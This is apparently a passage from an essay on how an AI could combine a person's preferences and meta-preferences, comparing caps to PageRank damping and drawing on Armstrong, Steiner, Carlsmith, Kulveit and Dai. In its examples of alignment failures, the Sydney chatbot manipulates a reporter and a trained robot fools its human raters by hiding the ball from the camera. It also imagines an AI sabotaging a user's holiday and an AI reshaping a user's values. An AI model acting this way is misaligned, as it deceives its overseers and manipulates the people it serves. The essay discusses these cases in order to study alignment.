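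Masuyama explains that the jumps keep closed groups of pages from taking all the rank and ensure a unique solution for the ranks. The cap does the same for the woman's values. The main difference is that standard PageRank gives every page the same baseline, while preference synthesis uses the person's own starting weights.

The protection is only partial, though. In *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor*, Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham studied two samples of the web, one of about 319,000 pages from a French research institute's site and one of about 764,000 pages around French mathematics and computing laboratories. They looked at pages from which a surfer could return to the main body of the web only by a random jump. The second sample had just 4,103 of them. With Google's original damping factor of 0.85, these pages' share of total rank was 1.95 times their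 share of pages in the first sample and 3.44 times in the second. They point out that this rewards people for building groups of pages that link only to each other.

Similarly, R still ends with four times its starting weight at a cap of 0.5, and with more than seven times at a cap of 0.85.

The cap also protects a value more when that value gives away less of its endorsement. If A keeps a share p of its own unit and gets nothing back from R, then under a cap of c it ends at 0.9 × (1 − c)/(1 − cp). This has the same form as the bounds that Avrachenkov and colleagues derive for the main body of the web. In the earlier variant, A kept nine-tenths of its unit but still lost nearly everything after fifty unrestricted rounds. It would keep 0.47 with a cap of 0.9, and 0.82 with a cap of 0.5. The main body of the web also passes very little of its rank to pages outside it, so its rank falls slowly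 until the damping factor is close to 1, and then collapses.

### Weak and fervent meta-preferences

Armstrong also wants to limit the influence of meta-preferences, but he relies on their measured weights instead of a cap. He adopted his early rule that higher-order preferences override all lower ones because, as he explains in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he couldn't see how to weigh the levels against each other. He recognized the drawback, writing that a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. Under strict precedence, that desire would override a love of daydreaming, however strong.

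After he dropped the rule, he gave the example that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy.

Armstrong applies the same reasoning to meta-preferences that people hold fervently. A reader asked whether his synthesis could include a strong wish to follow the true morality, if one exists. Armstrong replied that it very easily could, but that the wish would have a large but not dominating role. He was sure the reader felt strongly about it, but doubted that the feeling was absurdly strong compared with the reader's other preferences at other moments in life. Someone absorbed in an argument about ethics may feel that nothing else matters, then feel quite differently the next day at his daughter's birthday party.

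Armstrong acknowledges that this reply has an awkward consequence. People usually suppose that a true morality, if there is one, would convince anyone who understood it. A synthesis that gave it a large but limited role would then restrict the influence of something the person would find entirely convincing. Armstrong said he was confused by the idea of a moral truth that fails to convince. Since nobody wants to believe true things only up to a point, someone who believes in moral truth would naturally conclude that its role should not be limited.

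Armstrong's limit also stops applying when a meta-preference is overwhelming. If the woman's respect for tradition had a starting weight of 0.99 and her friends had 0.01, his approach would let tradition dominate, since that is what she is like. A cap of 0.5 would leave her friends with at least half of their 0.01, which makes little practical difference. The two approaches differ in practice when weights grow during the calculation. A cap prevents repeated endorsement from raising R from 0.1 to 1, whereas measuring its starting weight accurately does not.

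### The wish to be rid of a prejudice

The main objection to the cap is that it also limits meta-preferences that should prevail. For example, a landlord might have grown up despising a neighbouring people but be convinced that he should judge applicants as individuals and that his prejudice should count for nothing. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that people can be prejudiced without wanting to be, and often without realising it. The landlord's conviction may therefore seldom come to mind and may get a low weight. The prejudice might start at 0.9 and the conviction at 0.1.

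The prejudice is a gut reaction and has no bearing on how much other preferences should count, so the procedure splits the prejudice's endorsement evenly. The conviction's endorsement goes entirely to itself.

| Endorsement from | to the prejudice | to the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conviction | 0 | 1 |

The matrix and starting weights are the same as the woman's. Without a cap, the landlord's prejudice would disappear, as he wishes. With a cap of 0.5, it keeps a weight of 0.6, and an AI choosing tenants for him would turn down the better applicant because of where she comes from.

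No value of c gets both cases right. A ends above 0.5 when c is below about 0.62, so a cap below that sends the AI to the woman's sick friend but also makes it discriminate on the landlord's behalf. If the cap is higher, the AI follows the landlord's conviction but keeps the woman at home with her family.

Under the cap, even a stronger conviction cannot remove all of a preference's weight. The manager's wish to be rid of her unease about certain applicants had a weight of 80, against 30 for the unease, or 0.73 and 0.27 as shares of the total. With the same endorsements and a cap of 0.5, the unease keeps two-thirds of its share, or 0.18. When two applicants are otherwise equally good, any remaining weight decides between them. The floor that protects the woman's friendships also protects a feeling that the manager wholly rejects.

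A designer might cap only the weight that endorsements add, and leave people free to remove weight from preferences they disown. But R ("Only what tradition approves counts") also removes weight, because it is a wish that everything else should stop counting. The exemption would therefore benefit R as much as it would the landlord's conviction.

Including more of the person's values helps somewhat. The landlord's conviction counts against only one preference, while R counts against all the others, and a larger matrix can represent this difference. Suppose a second landlord starts with a weight of 0.5 on care for his friends, 0.3 on a prejudice and 0.2 on a conviction that the prejudice shouldn't count. The care and the conviction each split their endorsement equally between themselves and each other, and the prejudice splits its endorsement three ways.

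| Value | Start | No cap | Cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for friends | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| Prejudice | 0.30 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Conviction | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.335 |

The unrestricted model works well here because it removes the prejudice and leaves his care for his friends unchanged. A designer could therefore use a strict cap for rules that reject nearly everything and a looser one for wishes aimed at a single preference. But the same matrix would also describe a young gangster who believes that pity is weakness. Loyalty to his gang would take the place of care for friends in the matrix, and pity would take the place of the prejudice. A looser cap would then help remove his pity, since the matrix doesn't show why one value rejects another.

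### Who sets the cap

PageRank's users have never agreed on the damping factor. According to Avrachenkov and colleagues, the original 0.85 was a compromise between reflecting the structure of the web and computing the ranks quickly. They argue for about 0.5 on grounds of fairness, but the value depends on how they define fairness. One of their three definitions gives 0.02 for one of their two samples and 0.16 for the other, and they set it aside because the ranking would then reflect little beyond the number of links to each page. The other two definitions give values between 0.5 and about 0.6.

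They also mention an earlier study of scientific citations that used 0.5 because readers who follow up references rarely go more than about two levels deep. This suggests setting c for a person by finding out how many times she would normally ask herself what she thinks of her own attitudes, then choosing the cap that gives that number of rounds on average. This would at least tie c to something about her, but it would also give meta-preferences more power in people who reflect more, and somebody has to decide whether that is desirable.

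Small changes in the cap can matter. Masuyama cites networks, constructed as worst cases, in which the top pages can appear in every possible order as the damping factor varies between 0.84999 and 0.85001. The order can also change in networks without closed groups. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) gives an example of ten pages, all reachable from one another, whose order changes at high damping factors. The paper suggests that the best damping factor may depend on which features of a page's position one considers important.

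For the woman, the effect is milder. Her friends end with a weight of 0.51 if c is 0.6 and 0.47 if c is 0.65, which is enough to change whether the AI visits the sick friend. But as c ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, their weight stays between 0.68 and 0.42, so both her friends and her tradition keep a substantial role. If she could live with any of these outcomes, it is much more important for the designer to avoid values of c near 1 than to find exactly the right one.

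Masuyama proposes a ranking method that needs no damping factor. It sorts pages by whether they belong to closed groups, ranks each class separately and combines the results. He acknowledges that the scores may be sensitive to network changes that alter the grouping. For the woman, the result could therefore depend on whether R gives friendship a hundredth of its endorsement or none.

A cap makes the result less sensitive to such details. If R gives a tenth of its endorsement back to A instead of nothing, A's final weight rises from 0 to 0.17 in the unrestricted model. With a cap of 0.5, it rises only from 0.60 to 0.625.

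In exchange, the result depends more on the starting weights. *On the Localization of the Personalized PageRank of Complex Networks* (2012) works out, for any fixed damping factor, the range of scores a page can have as the baseline varies. By the same calculation, A's final weight can be anything from 0 to 0.67 with a cap of 0.5, and from 0 to 0.18 with a cap of 0.9, depending on where it starts. With no cap, A always ends at 0. A single fixed point is guaranteed only once the starting weights are given.

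The example of the two rival traditions, R and S, shows this more directly. With a cap of 0.5, A ends at 0.53, R at 0.28 and S at 0.18. The traditions' combined share is 0.47, which is an improvement, since without the cap they take the whole. But R still leads S by 0.1, as it did at the start, and swapping their starting weights would still reverse their order. If the gap came from the phrasing of a question, the cap does not correct it.

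So the cap moves some of the arbitrariness from the pattern of endorsements to the starting weights, which is an improvement if the designer can measure the starting weights better. A person can check the starting weights. The woman can say whether she cares about her friends nine times as much as about tradition, but she would struggle to say how her respect for tradition divides its support. The starting weights are also where the landlord's prejudice is strongest.

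The protection also disappears if the result of one synthesis becomes the starting point of the next. Each synthesis with a cap of 0.5 multiplies A's weight by two-thirds, so the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.27, and is below 0.02 after ten repetitions. A lower cap only delays this. *Fixed points of Personalized PageRank centrality* (2025) studies which baselines PageRank returns unchanged in networks where one connected group of pages links to another that doesn't link back. For every damping factor below 1, there is only one such baseline, and it gives the first group no weight.

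A designer can avoid this by measuring the starting weights again each time. That may not be enough if an AI has been arranging the woman's life in the meantime. After a year of family days and few visits to friends, she may really care less about her friends, and a new measurement would record the change as her own preference.

### Limits on what a system may do

Kanwal and Tran (2026) deal with this problem in *Constructive Alignment* by treating meta-preferences as constraints on a system's behaviour. The system estimates the person's well-being, including how far her preferences are satisfied, and tries to improve it. Meta-preferences rule out some policies (ways for the system to behave over time), and the system chooses the best of those that remain. Because meta-preferences add nothing to the well-being estimate, they have no weight that they could increase by endorsing themselves.

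They propose five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may shift her preferences.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors underlying her preferences should not be expected to grow.
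- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Bounded influence is the closest to a cap. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap between the two must never exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps over all time steps must stay within a budget. If the system's influence keeps the woman's care for her friends 0.1 below the baseline, and the system measures the gap monthly, it uses up a budget of 1 after ten months. As written, the first limit applies to the distance from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The system could therefore cover that whole distance in a single step. Like the cap's floor, bounded influence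 keeps the person near a reference point. Its reference point can move as she develops, so it suits someone who is still growing up better than fixed starting weights do.

Some of the other constraints would not protect the woman on their own. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences she has at the end, so if the system had turned her into someone who cares only about tradition, she would approve of the change. Inner coherence could also favour the change, since a person with one overriding value has little inner conflict. Preventing the change therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

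The landlord is a problem for this proposal as well, because a tight limit on influence would stop a system from helping him overcome his prejudice. Kanwal and Tran concede a similar point. They write that a baseline of no intervention is useful against manipulation but insufficient where a person's existing preferences encode discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve agency.

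Their epistemic constraint partly distinguishes the two cases. The landlord may believe that people from the neighbouring country damage property or don't pay their rent. If those beliefs are false, a system could correct them, and his prejudice might weaken without anyone having to decide how much his conviction should count. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when researchers corrected the mistaken folk theories behind them. The woman's care for her friends probably doesn't rest on any such error. But the constraint covers only factual mistakes, not moral disagreement, so it doesn't help with a prejudice that persists despite accurate information.

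The proposal also leaves more for a designer to decide than the cap does. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the influence budget, the permitted levels of conflict and regret, the measure of distance between preferences, and the baseline, and they say that each choice involves normative commitments. Setting very strict limits would not be neutral either. Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier proposal to accept only policies at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold, and they expect it would often recommend doing nothing. Their constraints also don't combine the woman's object-level preferences, so a system that satisfied all five would still need a way to weigh her friends against her tradition.

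## The view that several stable outcomes are acceptable

On this view, if the woman could live with any of the weights that a cap between 0.4 and 0.7 gives her friends, none of them has to be the correct one. The view holds that a person has no single true set of values for a procedure to find, so it is no failure if her preferences could settle in several ways, and the designer only has to avoid the bad ones.

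### The self-unalignment problem

The view is easiest to understand as a reply to *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023). Researchers usually describe an AI as aligned with a person when it does what the person wants. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether people are aligned with themselves. They find that under most definitions of alignment, people either are not or it is unclear whether they are.

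In their toy model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns those goals into actions. "What the person wants" could mean what the mechanism produces, the goals of the separate parts, or what a more efficient mechanism would produce.

An AI can go wrong with each meaning. Suppose a man asks an assistant to make him more productive at work. An AI that serves the request itself might make him stop caring about his friends, sport and art, because they compete with work for his attention. An AI that serves the parts might ignore a request. If he asks it to find a holiday destination for himself and his partner, it might simulate years of his inner debates, conclude that he really wants to break up, and book somewhere horrible to cause the breakup.

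An AI could also learn the whole system and then give every part more time to think. But some values take more work to compute than others, and nobody knows which parts would gain from the extra time. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a related theorem by Critch, which says that a machine serving several players efficiently will, over time, give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Within one person, a part that cares about something important could lose influence because it forecasts badly. Kulveit and Hadshar call this solution somewhat cruel.

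Kulveit and Hadshar argue that naive attempts to settle such conflicts with meta-preferences only move the conflict up a level. Several combinations of preferences and meta-preferences may each be stable, and the AI then has to choose between them. They suspect that humans have many such fixed points, possibly infinitely many. The rival traditions R and S were a simple example, since every division of the weight between them was stable.

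They conclude that if designers have no explicit idea how an AI handles these conflicts, the result "can be pretty much anything". Their main example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking, memorable story, which Sydney gave him.

### Why a unique answer is suspect

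In a comment under the post, Charlie Steiner accepts that there are many fixed points but denies that this is a problem. People are physical systems, and an observer has more than one way to model them as having preferences. Steiner therefore thinks any process with a supposedly unique fixed point "puts its thumb on the scales" somewhere. He adds that plenty of the fixed points are good and that none is the only right one.

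The woman's first matrix supports his point about the scales. Its single fixed point, with all the weight on tradition, depended on the designer choosing to represent her friendships' lack of a view as an even split. A cap also gives a unique result, but only after somebody has chosen its size. These examples don't prove that every procedure contains such a choice, since some people's values may endorse one another so clearly that any sensible designer would write down much the same matrix.

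Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people setting up a process they don't understand and ending up in a bad place. He would expect reasonable results if humans deliberated in isolation for thousands of years, because we partly understand how humans deliberate. He would not trust a series of increasingly powerful language models to deliberate for as long and decide how to train their successors. Steiner said this was fair enough.

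This concession is smaller than it looks, because Steiner had already said that we need a reasoning process we can trust by our own standards. The two mainly disagree about how hard it is to build one. Steiner's confidence that we would then "go somewhere fine" depends on that process, since an AI could still reach a bad fixed point even if many good ones exist.

### Meta-preferences as patches

Steiner prefers patches, which are quickly shrinking corrections to the object level, over the generator camp's single model of a person. Patches can come from different parts of a mixed model, so a smoker's view of his craving and his view of his strictness can come from different simulated minds.

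Steiner imagines an AI that has learned many patterns in human behaviour and speech. A designer uses examples to pick out the pattern for "what humans want", then asks for what humans would want under Yudkowsky's idealised conditions, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The AI responds by selecting a slightly different pattern, one that fits what people say and do about self-improvement, without simulating anyone's improvement.

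People do something similar when they ask what a better person would do. They usually consult an idea of a better person that they already have, rather than imagining years of moral growth. This keeps the answer close to familiar ideas, so the man in Armstrong's example could become more compassionate without ending up valuing rocks as much as humans. But it also limits the correction to what people already consider an improvement. Steiner acknowledges that a designer might want to simulate real reflection more explicitly, and that an AI's patterns may not match human concepts.

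For the result to stay near the starting point, the first correction has to be small and the later ones have to shrink quickly. In the woman's unrestricted model, each round took half as much from her friends as the one before, but the first was large enough that together the rounds removed their whole 0.9. If the first had taken only 0.1 and the later ones had halved in the same way, the total loss could not have exceeded 0.2, and her friends would have kept at least 0.7.

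### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner argues against the idea of a single true set of values in a series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. The last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, gives the example of trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, so the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces.

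The usual argument is that even if an AI has learned a very good approximation of someone's values, pursuing it hard will probably lead to situations that score highly on the approximation but not on the true values. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart. It makes learning values look hopeless, because the AI has to hit an almost impossibly small target.

Steiner denies that a person has one true set of preferences. In his talk on meta-preferences, he describes preferences as a pattern that we use to predict people and talk about them. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain could leave room for several accounts of what she wants. For example, he says that "I like dancing" and "I like tasting sugar" rely on different models of himself, one that divides his day into activities and another that describes brief sensations. Neither model is the true one, but an AI that kept him at home eating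 sugar would clearly have combined them badly.

In what Steiner calls Relative Goodhart, an observer compares each reading of a person's values with other reasonable readings. An AI that optimises hard for one reading will often produce results that look bad under the others. The original warning against extreme optimisation therefore still holds, but the designer can apply it by comparing the available readings instead of relying on an unknown standard.

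Giving up the idea of true values also changes how an AI should combine the readings. Suppose nine models of your taste in food rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and a tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model were correct and you didn't know which, it would be natural to average the scores, and the average of 101.8 would beat a meal that all ten models rate at 8. Steiner thinks the AI should be wary of the first meal. If none of the models is uniquely correct, the huge score is no evidence of an extraordinary meal, and probably means that the tenth model's output no longer makes sense. He suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models, or penalising options whose scores differ between models.

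Steiner extends this to the future in general. He expects the idea of a human preference to break down in the strange possible worlds where models of our preferences diverge, and he counts that as bad, though some people imagine that one of those worlds might be superb.

### A test that refers to itself

Steiner also says that an AI behaves badly if it models people in ways that their own meta-preferences reject. This test is circular, because the AI needs a model of people before it can learn their meta-preferences. Steiner acknowledges the circularity and says he finds it acceptable.

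Steiner's reason is that no principle independent of humans selects the right model of a human. A designer who insisted on such a principle would be imposing a choice without admitting it. Steiner thinks we may want an AI to reason about us in a particular way without having any deep justification. Every value learner also needs a starting point, and even the decision to learn the values of humans, rather than those of the evolution that produced them, expresses a preference about how to learn.

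This explains why the circle is hard to avoid, but a bad model can pass the same test. An AI that modelled the manager mainly through her gut feelings would conclude that she approved of its method, because one of those feelings is that gut feelings deserve more trust. Steiner knows that the outcome depends on the starting point, and he lists how to design a value learner's initial state as one of his unsolved problems.

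### Which ideal self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar position from metaethics. His essay on idealised values examines the view that something is valuable for you if an ideal version of you would value it. There are many ways to construct such a version. You might read the same books in a different order, or meet different people first, and arrive at very different values.

More information doesn't always help someone choose among these versions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say the book had shown him a better way to live, while his present self would call it brainwashing. If there is no independent truth about value, no further fact settles whether his ideal self should be one who has read it.

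He could choose the procedure that he trusts now, but he may be divided about that as well. Or he could choose the procedure that his ideal self would endorse, but that test is too easy to pass, or in Carlsmith's words, "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could also make him grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith answers that the person has to decide, and that her decision partly creates her values. Her possible ideal selves are advisers whose opinions she can follow or reject. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his ideal self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, and Carlsmith replied that he could refuse to follow it. She can still make a mistake by her own lights, for example by devoting her life to eating bricks or torturing cats when hardly any plausible version of her wants to do either.

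Someone might still argue that the woman should always defer to reflection, since she gains if all the versions agree and loses nothing if they don't. A reader of the essay objected that a person with firm convictions could give them up for the partly arbitrary result of a procedure she barely understands. The woman has such convictions about her friendships.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) applies this to AI. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts there is one correct way to extend our existing moral practices to that question. People may still care a great deal about how an AI extends those practices, because one way is theirs, even if they can't describe it.

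### What counts as a good outcome

Defenders of this view need a standard for calling many outcomes good, and they have given up the obvious one, the person's true values. If they judge each outcome by the final values in it, almost every outcome passes, including the one where tradition has all the weight. If they judge outcomes by her present values, they have to justify giving those values that authority, especially when the values include a prejudice like the landlord's.

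Steiner instead looks for overlap between the reasonable readings. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that an AI should aim for "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". The case of the woman and her sick friend shows how this could work. An AI might have three readings of her values: her starting weights, her weights under a cap of 0.5, and her weights after unlimited rounds. She could spend the whole day with her friend, spend it at home, or visit in the morning and join her family for dinner. In this example, the third plan scores 0.7 for friendship and 0.8 for tradition.

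| Plan | Starting weights | Cap of 0.5 | Unlimited rounds | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all day | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Visit, then family dinner | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The third plan does well on every reading, so the AI can act without deciding which reading is right. A cautious AI that compares plans by their lowest scores would easily choose it.

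But suppose the friend lives too far away for a morning visit. Under the same cautious rule, the woman now stays at home, because 0.10 is more than 0. The most extreme reading decides the outcome, even though the other two favour going. Averaging doesn't separate the two remaining plans, since both average 0.5. If the designer excludes the third reading as unreasonable, she goes to her friend under either rule. The AI therefore still acts on one outcome, chosen by the designer's judgement of what is reasonable.

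### Staying where the readings agree

An AI could try to avoid such cases by keeping the world within the range where the readings mostly agree. According to Steiner, limits on an AI's side effects help keep it in familiar situations, but they do little to rule out bad options there and give people few ways to express how they want an AI to model them. An AI that imitated human reasoning would handle meta-preferences better, but Steiner suspects it would have to become less human to compete with other systems.

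Human supervision has similar gaps. It works while people understand what the AI is doing, but they can be fooled. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball approved when it only put its hand between the ball and the camera. Steiner does not present any of these methods as a complete solution.

A commenter on the post pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner had agreed only that an AI should look at unfamiliar situations and decline to enter them. That doesn't help if declining also leads to an unfamiliar situation.

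Carlsmith thinks the danger is often smaller than this suggests. A concept only has to survive as much optimisation as the AI actually applies. An AI that keeps its conduct honest will meet fewer bizarre cases than one that tries to maximise honesty. Unclear cases may also matter less. If you value life and can't say whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, the features that make you unsure may also make you value it less. This is plausible for the computer pattern but not for the case of the sick friend, which is difficult because two things the woman plainly values conflict.

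An AI can also postpone the choice. In *On navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith recommends keeping humanity's options open so that our descendants can answer questions that we can't. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes a similar policy, "option value maximization", of gathering generally useful resources and avoiding possible moral catastrophes until moral philosophy is more developed. Such a policy suits decisions that can wait, but it requires some agreement now about what would be a catastrophe, and the woman's readings differ on whether losing her friends would be one.

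For ordinary decisions, the simplest answer is to ask the woman. This fits Carlsmith's view that the choice is partly hers to make, and he expects AIs will often be able to ask when they are unsure. But he also describes cases where an AI can predict that presenting a question differently will reverse the answer. If the AI predicts that she will choose her friend when it mentions the illness first, and her family when it mentions the holiday first, it can't leave the choice entirely to her, because it has to decide which to mention first.

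## The view that the check must come from outside the person's own endorsements

Asking the woman works only if her answers are a good guide to how much her preferences should count. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that this is true of most people. In 2019 he told Armstrong that following a person's own meta-preferences would worry him less if the person were someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, but that he thought a lot of people have terrible meta-preferences.

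Even sensible meta-preferences differ from person to person and lead to different conclusions, which can't all be right if there are moral truths. Dai's example is total hedonic utilitarianism, the theory that only the sum of pleasure minus pain matters. If this theory is true and the synthesis devotes only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it, Dai would consider the outcome terrible. The outcome might also be permanent, because a powerful AI could lock in people's present values before anyone knew how to assess them.

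Dai would therefore like to see progress first in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy well. He has a small hope that someone will find a method that most careful philosophers recognise as right, much as scientists now largely agree on how to do science. If no one does, he thinks the world would need to coordinate so that competition doesn't force developers to lock in values early. He accepts that this is paternalism, at least about how people should reason.

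Armstrong answered that he would give terrible meta-preferences less weight than the preferences beneath them. That would protect the woman's friends from her rule that only tradition counts (R). But someone has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and R is not terrible by its own standard. A general policy of favouring lower-level preferences would avoid that decision, but it would also protect the landlord's prejudice from his conviction that he should judge applicants as individuals.

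Armstrong also said that he would defer to a specific metaethics, a theory of what values are, if someone gave compelling reasons for following it. He thinks this very unlikely, since moral realism has seemed less coherent to him the more he has worked on the subject. If the reasons have to convince Armstrong, he has accepted a check from outside the person, but if they have to convince her, the result again depends on her own meta-preferences, including the terrible ones.

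Dai also pressed Armstrong on the easy case of MacAskill, who works out his values by doing philosophy. An AI that followed MacAskill's meta-preferences would apparently have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong replied that one could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied, but that Armstrong's own system would more likely produce something MacAskill found understandable, clumsy and partly ad hoc. Armstrong would call that adequate, but Dai has less reason to, because the parts MacAskill still objected to might be the important ones.

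Steiner has a related worry that doesn't depend on moral truth. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he writes that if he doesn't trust an AI, more steps of meta-reasoning make him trust it even less, because what people say about such reasoning would often be disastrous if carried out. He notes that the wish to preserve a self-image can make people say foolish things about remote situations. A man who prides himself on being tough may say over dinner that pity should never affect a decision. Saying so has no consequences for him, but an AI that acted on his statement would remove pity from his synthesis.

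Steiner traces the problem to Armstrong's method of consulting people through many short questions, with nothing to connect the answers. This would work if people were reliable about the principles for combining preferences. Since they aren't, he would rather have the AI build an explicit model of the person to provide consistency. The AI could then treat the dinner remark as evidence about the man, as a doctor treats a patient's claim to feel fine, without having to obey it.

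### Whether self-approval is evidence

Dai and Steiner both assume that a person's approval of her own values is weak evidence that those values deserve their weight. Whether this is true depends on how likely she would have been to approve of them even if they didn't deserve it.

Suppose a designer thinks that R has an even chance of being sound. "Sound" can mean true, if there are moral truths, or otherwise that the person would keep R if she were better informed. R's content guarantees its self-endorsement whether or not it is sound, so the endorsement gives the designer no evidence of soundness, and the designer's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

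Self-approval can be evidence that a value is sound, but only if the value could have failed its own test. For example, a man who wants to go along with what most people think may discover that most people think he should make up his own mind. Suppose a preference of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of passing if it is sound and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. If the designer is initially 50 per cent confident that the preference is sound, passing raises that confidence to 67 per cent and failing lowers it to 25 per cent.

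A very similar problem arises in the theory of knowledge. An inductive method is a rule for how strongly to believe something given the evidence. You want to use the most accurate method, but you need a method to estimate accuracy. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compares this to consumer magazines that publish rankings of consumer magazines. A reader who wanted to use the rankings to choose a magazine would first have to decide whose rankings to trust.

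Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who investigates whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes". Passing this test is too easy to earn her any trust. But nobody can go on fully trusting a method that fails, because anyone who trusts its estimates should switch to the rival they favor. The coherent Caligula passes the corresponding test for values, as kinder people may, and the test can't be used to choose between them.

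Even a person's rejection is weaker evidence when she is judging a whole synthesis of her preferences. Armstrong points out that people are often contrarian, so she might find fault with any utility function that an AI presented as the sum of her preferences.

One might guess that every inductive method would pass, as Lewis remarks in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, but he had proved that the test can be extremely selective and still select badly. Take a box of 16 balls, each red or blue, from which you have drawn one red ball. The methods he studies, which come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, add some imaginary balls to the sample, half of each colour. If the number of imaginary balls is λ, the chance that the next ball is red is:

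(1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ)

A larger λ makes the method's estimates more cautious. The method gives the next ball a two-thirds chance of being red when λ is 2 and a 100% chance when λ is 0.

Lewis measures accuracy by the squared errors in a method's estimates of how common each colour is. On this measure exactly one method in the family recommends itself, and when every ball so far has been the same colour, that method is the one with λ at 0. It is certain that all the balls are red, and if they were, it would make no errors. Every more cautious method recommends one slightly less cautious than itself. The table applies Lewis's equations to someone who starts with λ at 2 and keeps taking the advice:

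| Switches | λ | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

She ends up certain about the box after seeing a single ball. The woman's friendships lost their weight in the same way, through steps that each followed from the one before and added no new information.

Lewis calls this certainty clearly unreasonable. He still requires immodesty, but concludes that the test needs a wider range of methods or a different measure of accuracy, and he prefers to change the measure. He reached this conclusion because he judged that nobody should be certain after one ball, a judgement that was not part of the test.

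### Counter-induction and track records

Counter-inductive thinkers expect a pattern to break, where inductive thinkers expect it to continue. Counter-induction has mostly failed so far, so a counter-inductive thinker concludes that it will succeed next time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls such an argument rule-circular, meaning that it uses a rule to reach a conclusion about that rule. This differs from listing the conclusion among the premises, which makes an argument worthless. People can't avoid rule-circularity altogether, since anyone who tests her memory, for example, has to remember the results.

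The encyclopedia's answer is to presume that a way of reasoning is sound until there is a specific reason to doubt it, because justification has to start from the ways of reasoning we already use. This principle allows induction but rules out counter-induction because of its record of false conclusions.

Some meta-preferences have a record of this sort. The manager's feeling that gut feelings deserve more trust implies something about her judgement, which she could test by comparing the people she hired on instinct with those she hired after checking their references. If the first group did worse, she has a specific reason to trust her instincts less, even if she still feels strongly that they deserve more trust. R has no such record. A prediction fails when the ball turns out blue, but no event shows whether only tradition counts unless one already has a view about what matters.

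### When a value and its approval have the same cause

When a value has no track record, a designer can still ask where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave him the belief. He has lost his reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced the belief whatever the facts were. He shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, though, and one baobab species is in fact native to Australia.

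Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values in the same way. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. Global versions challenge all our moral values, while local versions challenge only a few, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

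In the woman's case, the argument can rest on upbringing rather than evolution. Her parents taught her the rule and taught her that nothing else counts. Her upbringing produced both the value and her approval of it, and would have done so whether or not the rule deserved any weight. The same point applies to an AI model that approves of values it acquired in training.

Looking at origins can also distinguish the woman's case from the landlord's, which a cap could not do. Suppose the landlord's prejudice came from his childhood, and his conviction came from twenty years of letting flats to people from the neighbouring country, whom he found no worse than anyone else. That experience could have led him to the opposite conviction if the tenants had been worse. A designer therefore has some reason to let the conviction remove his prejudice, but no similar reason to let R remove the woman's friendships.

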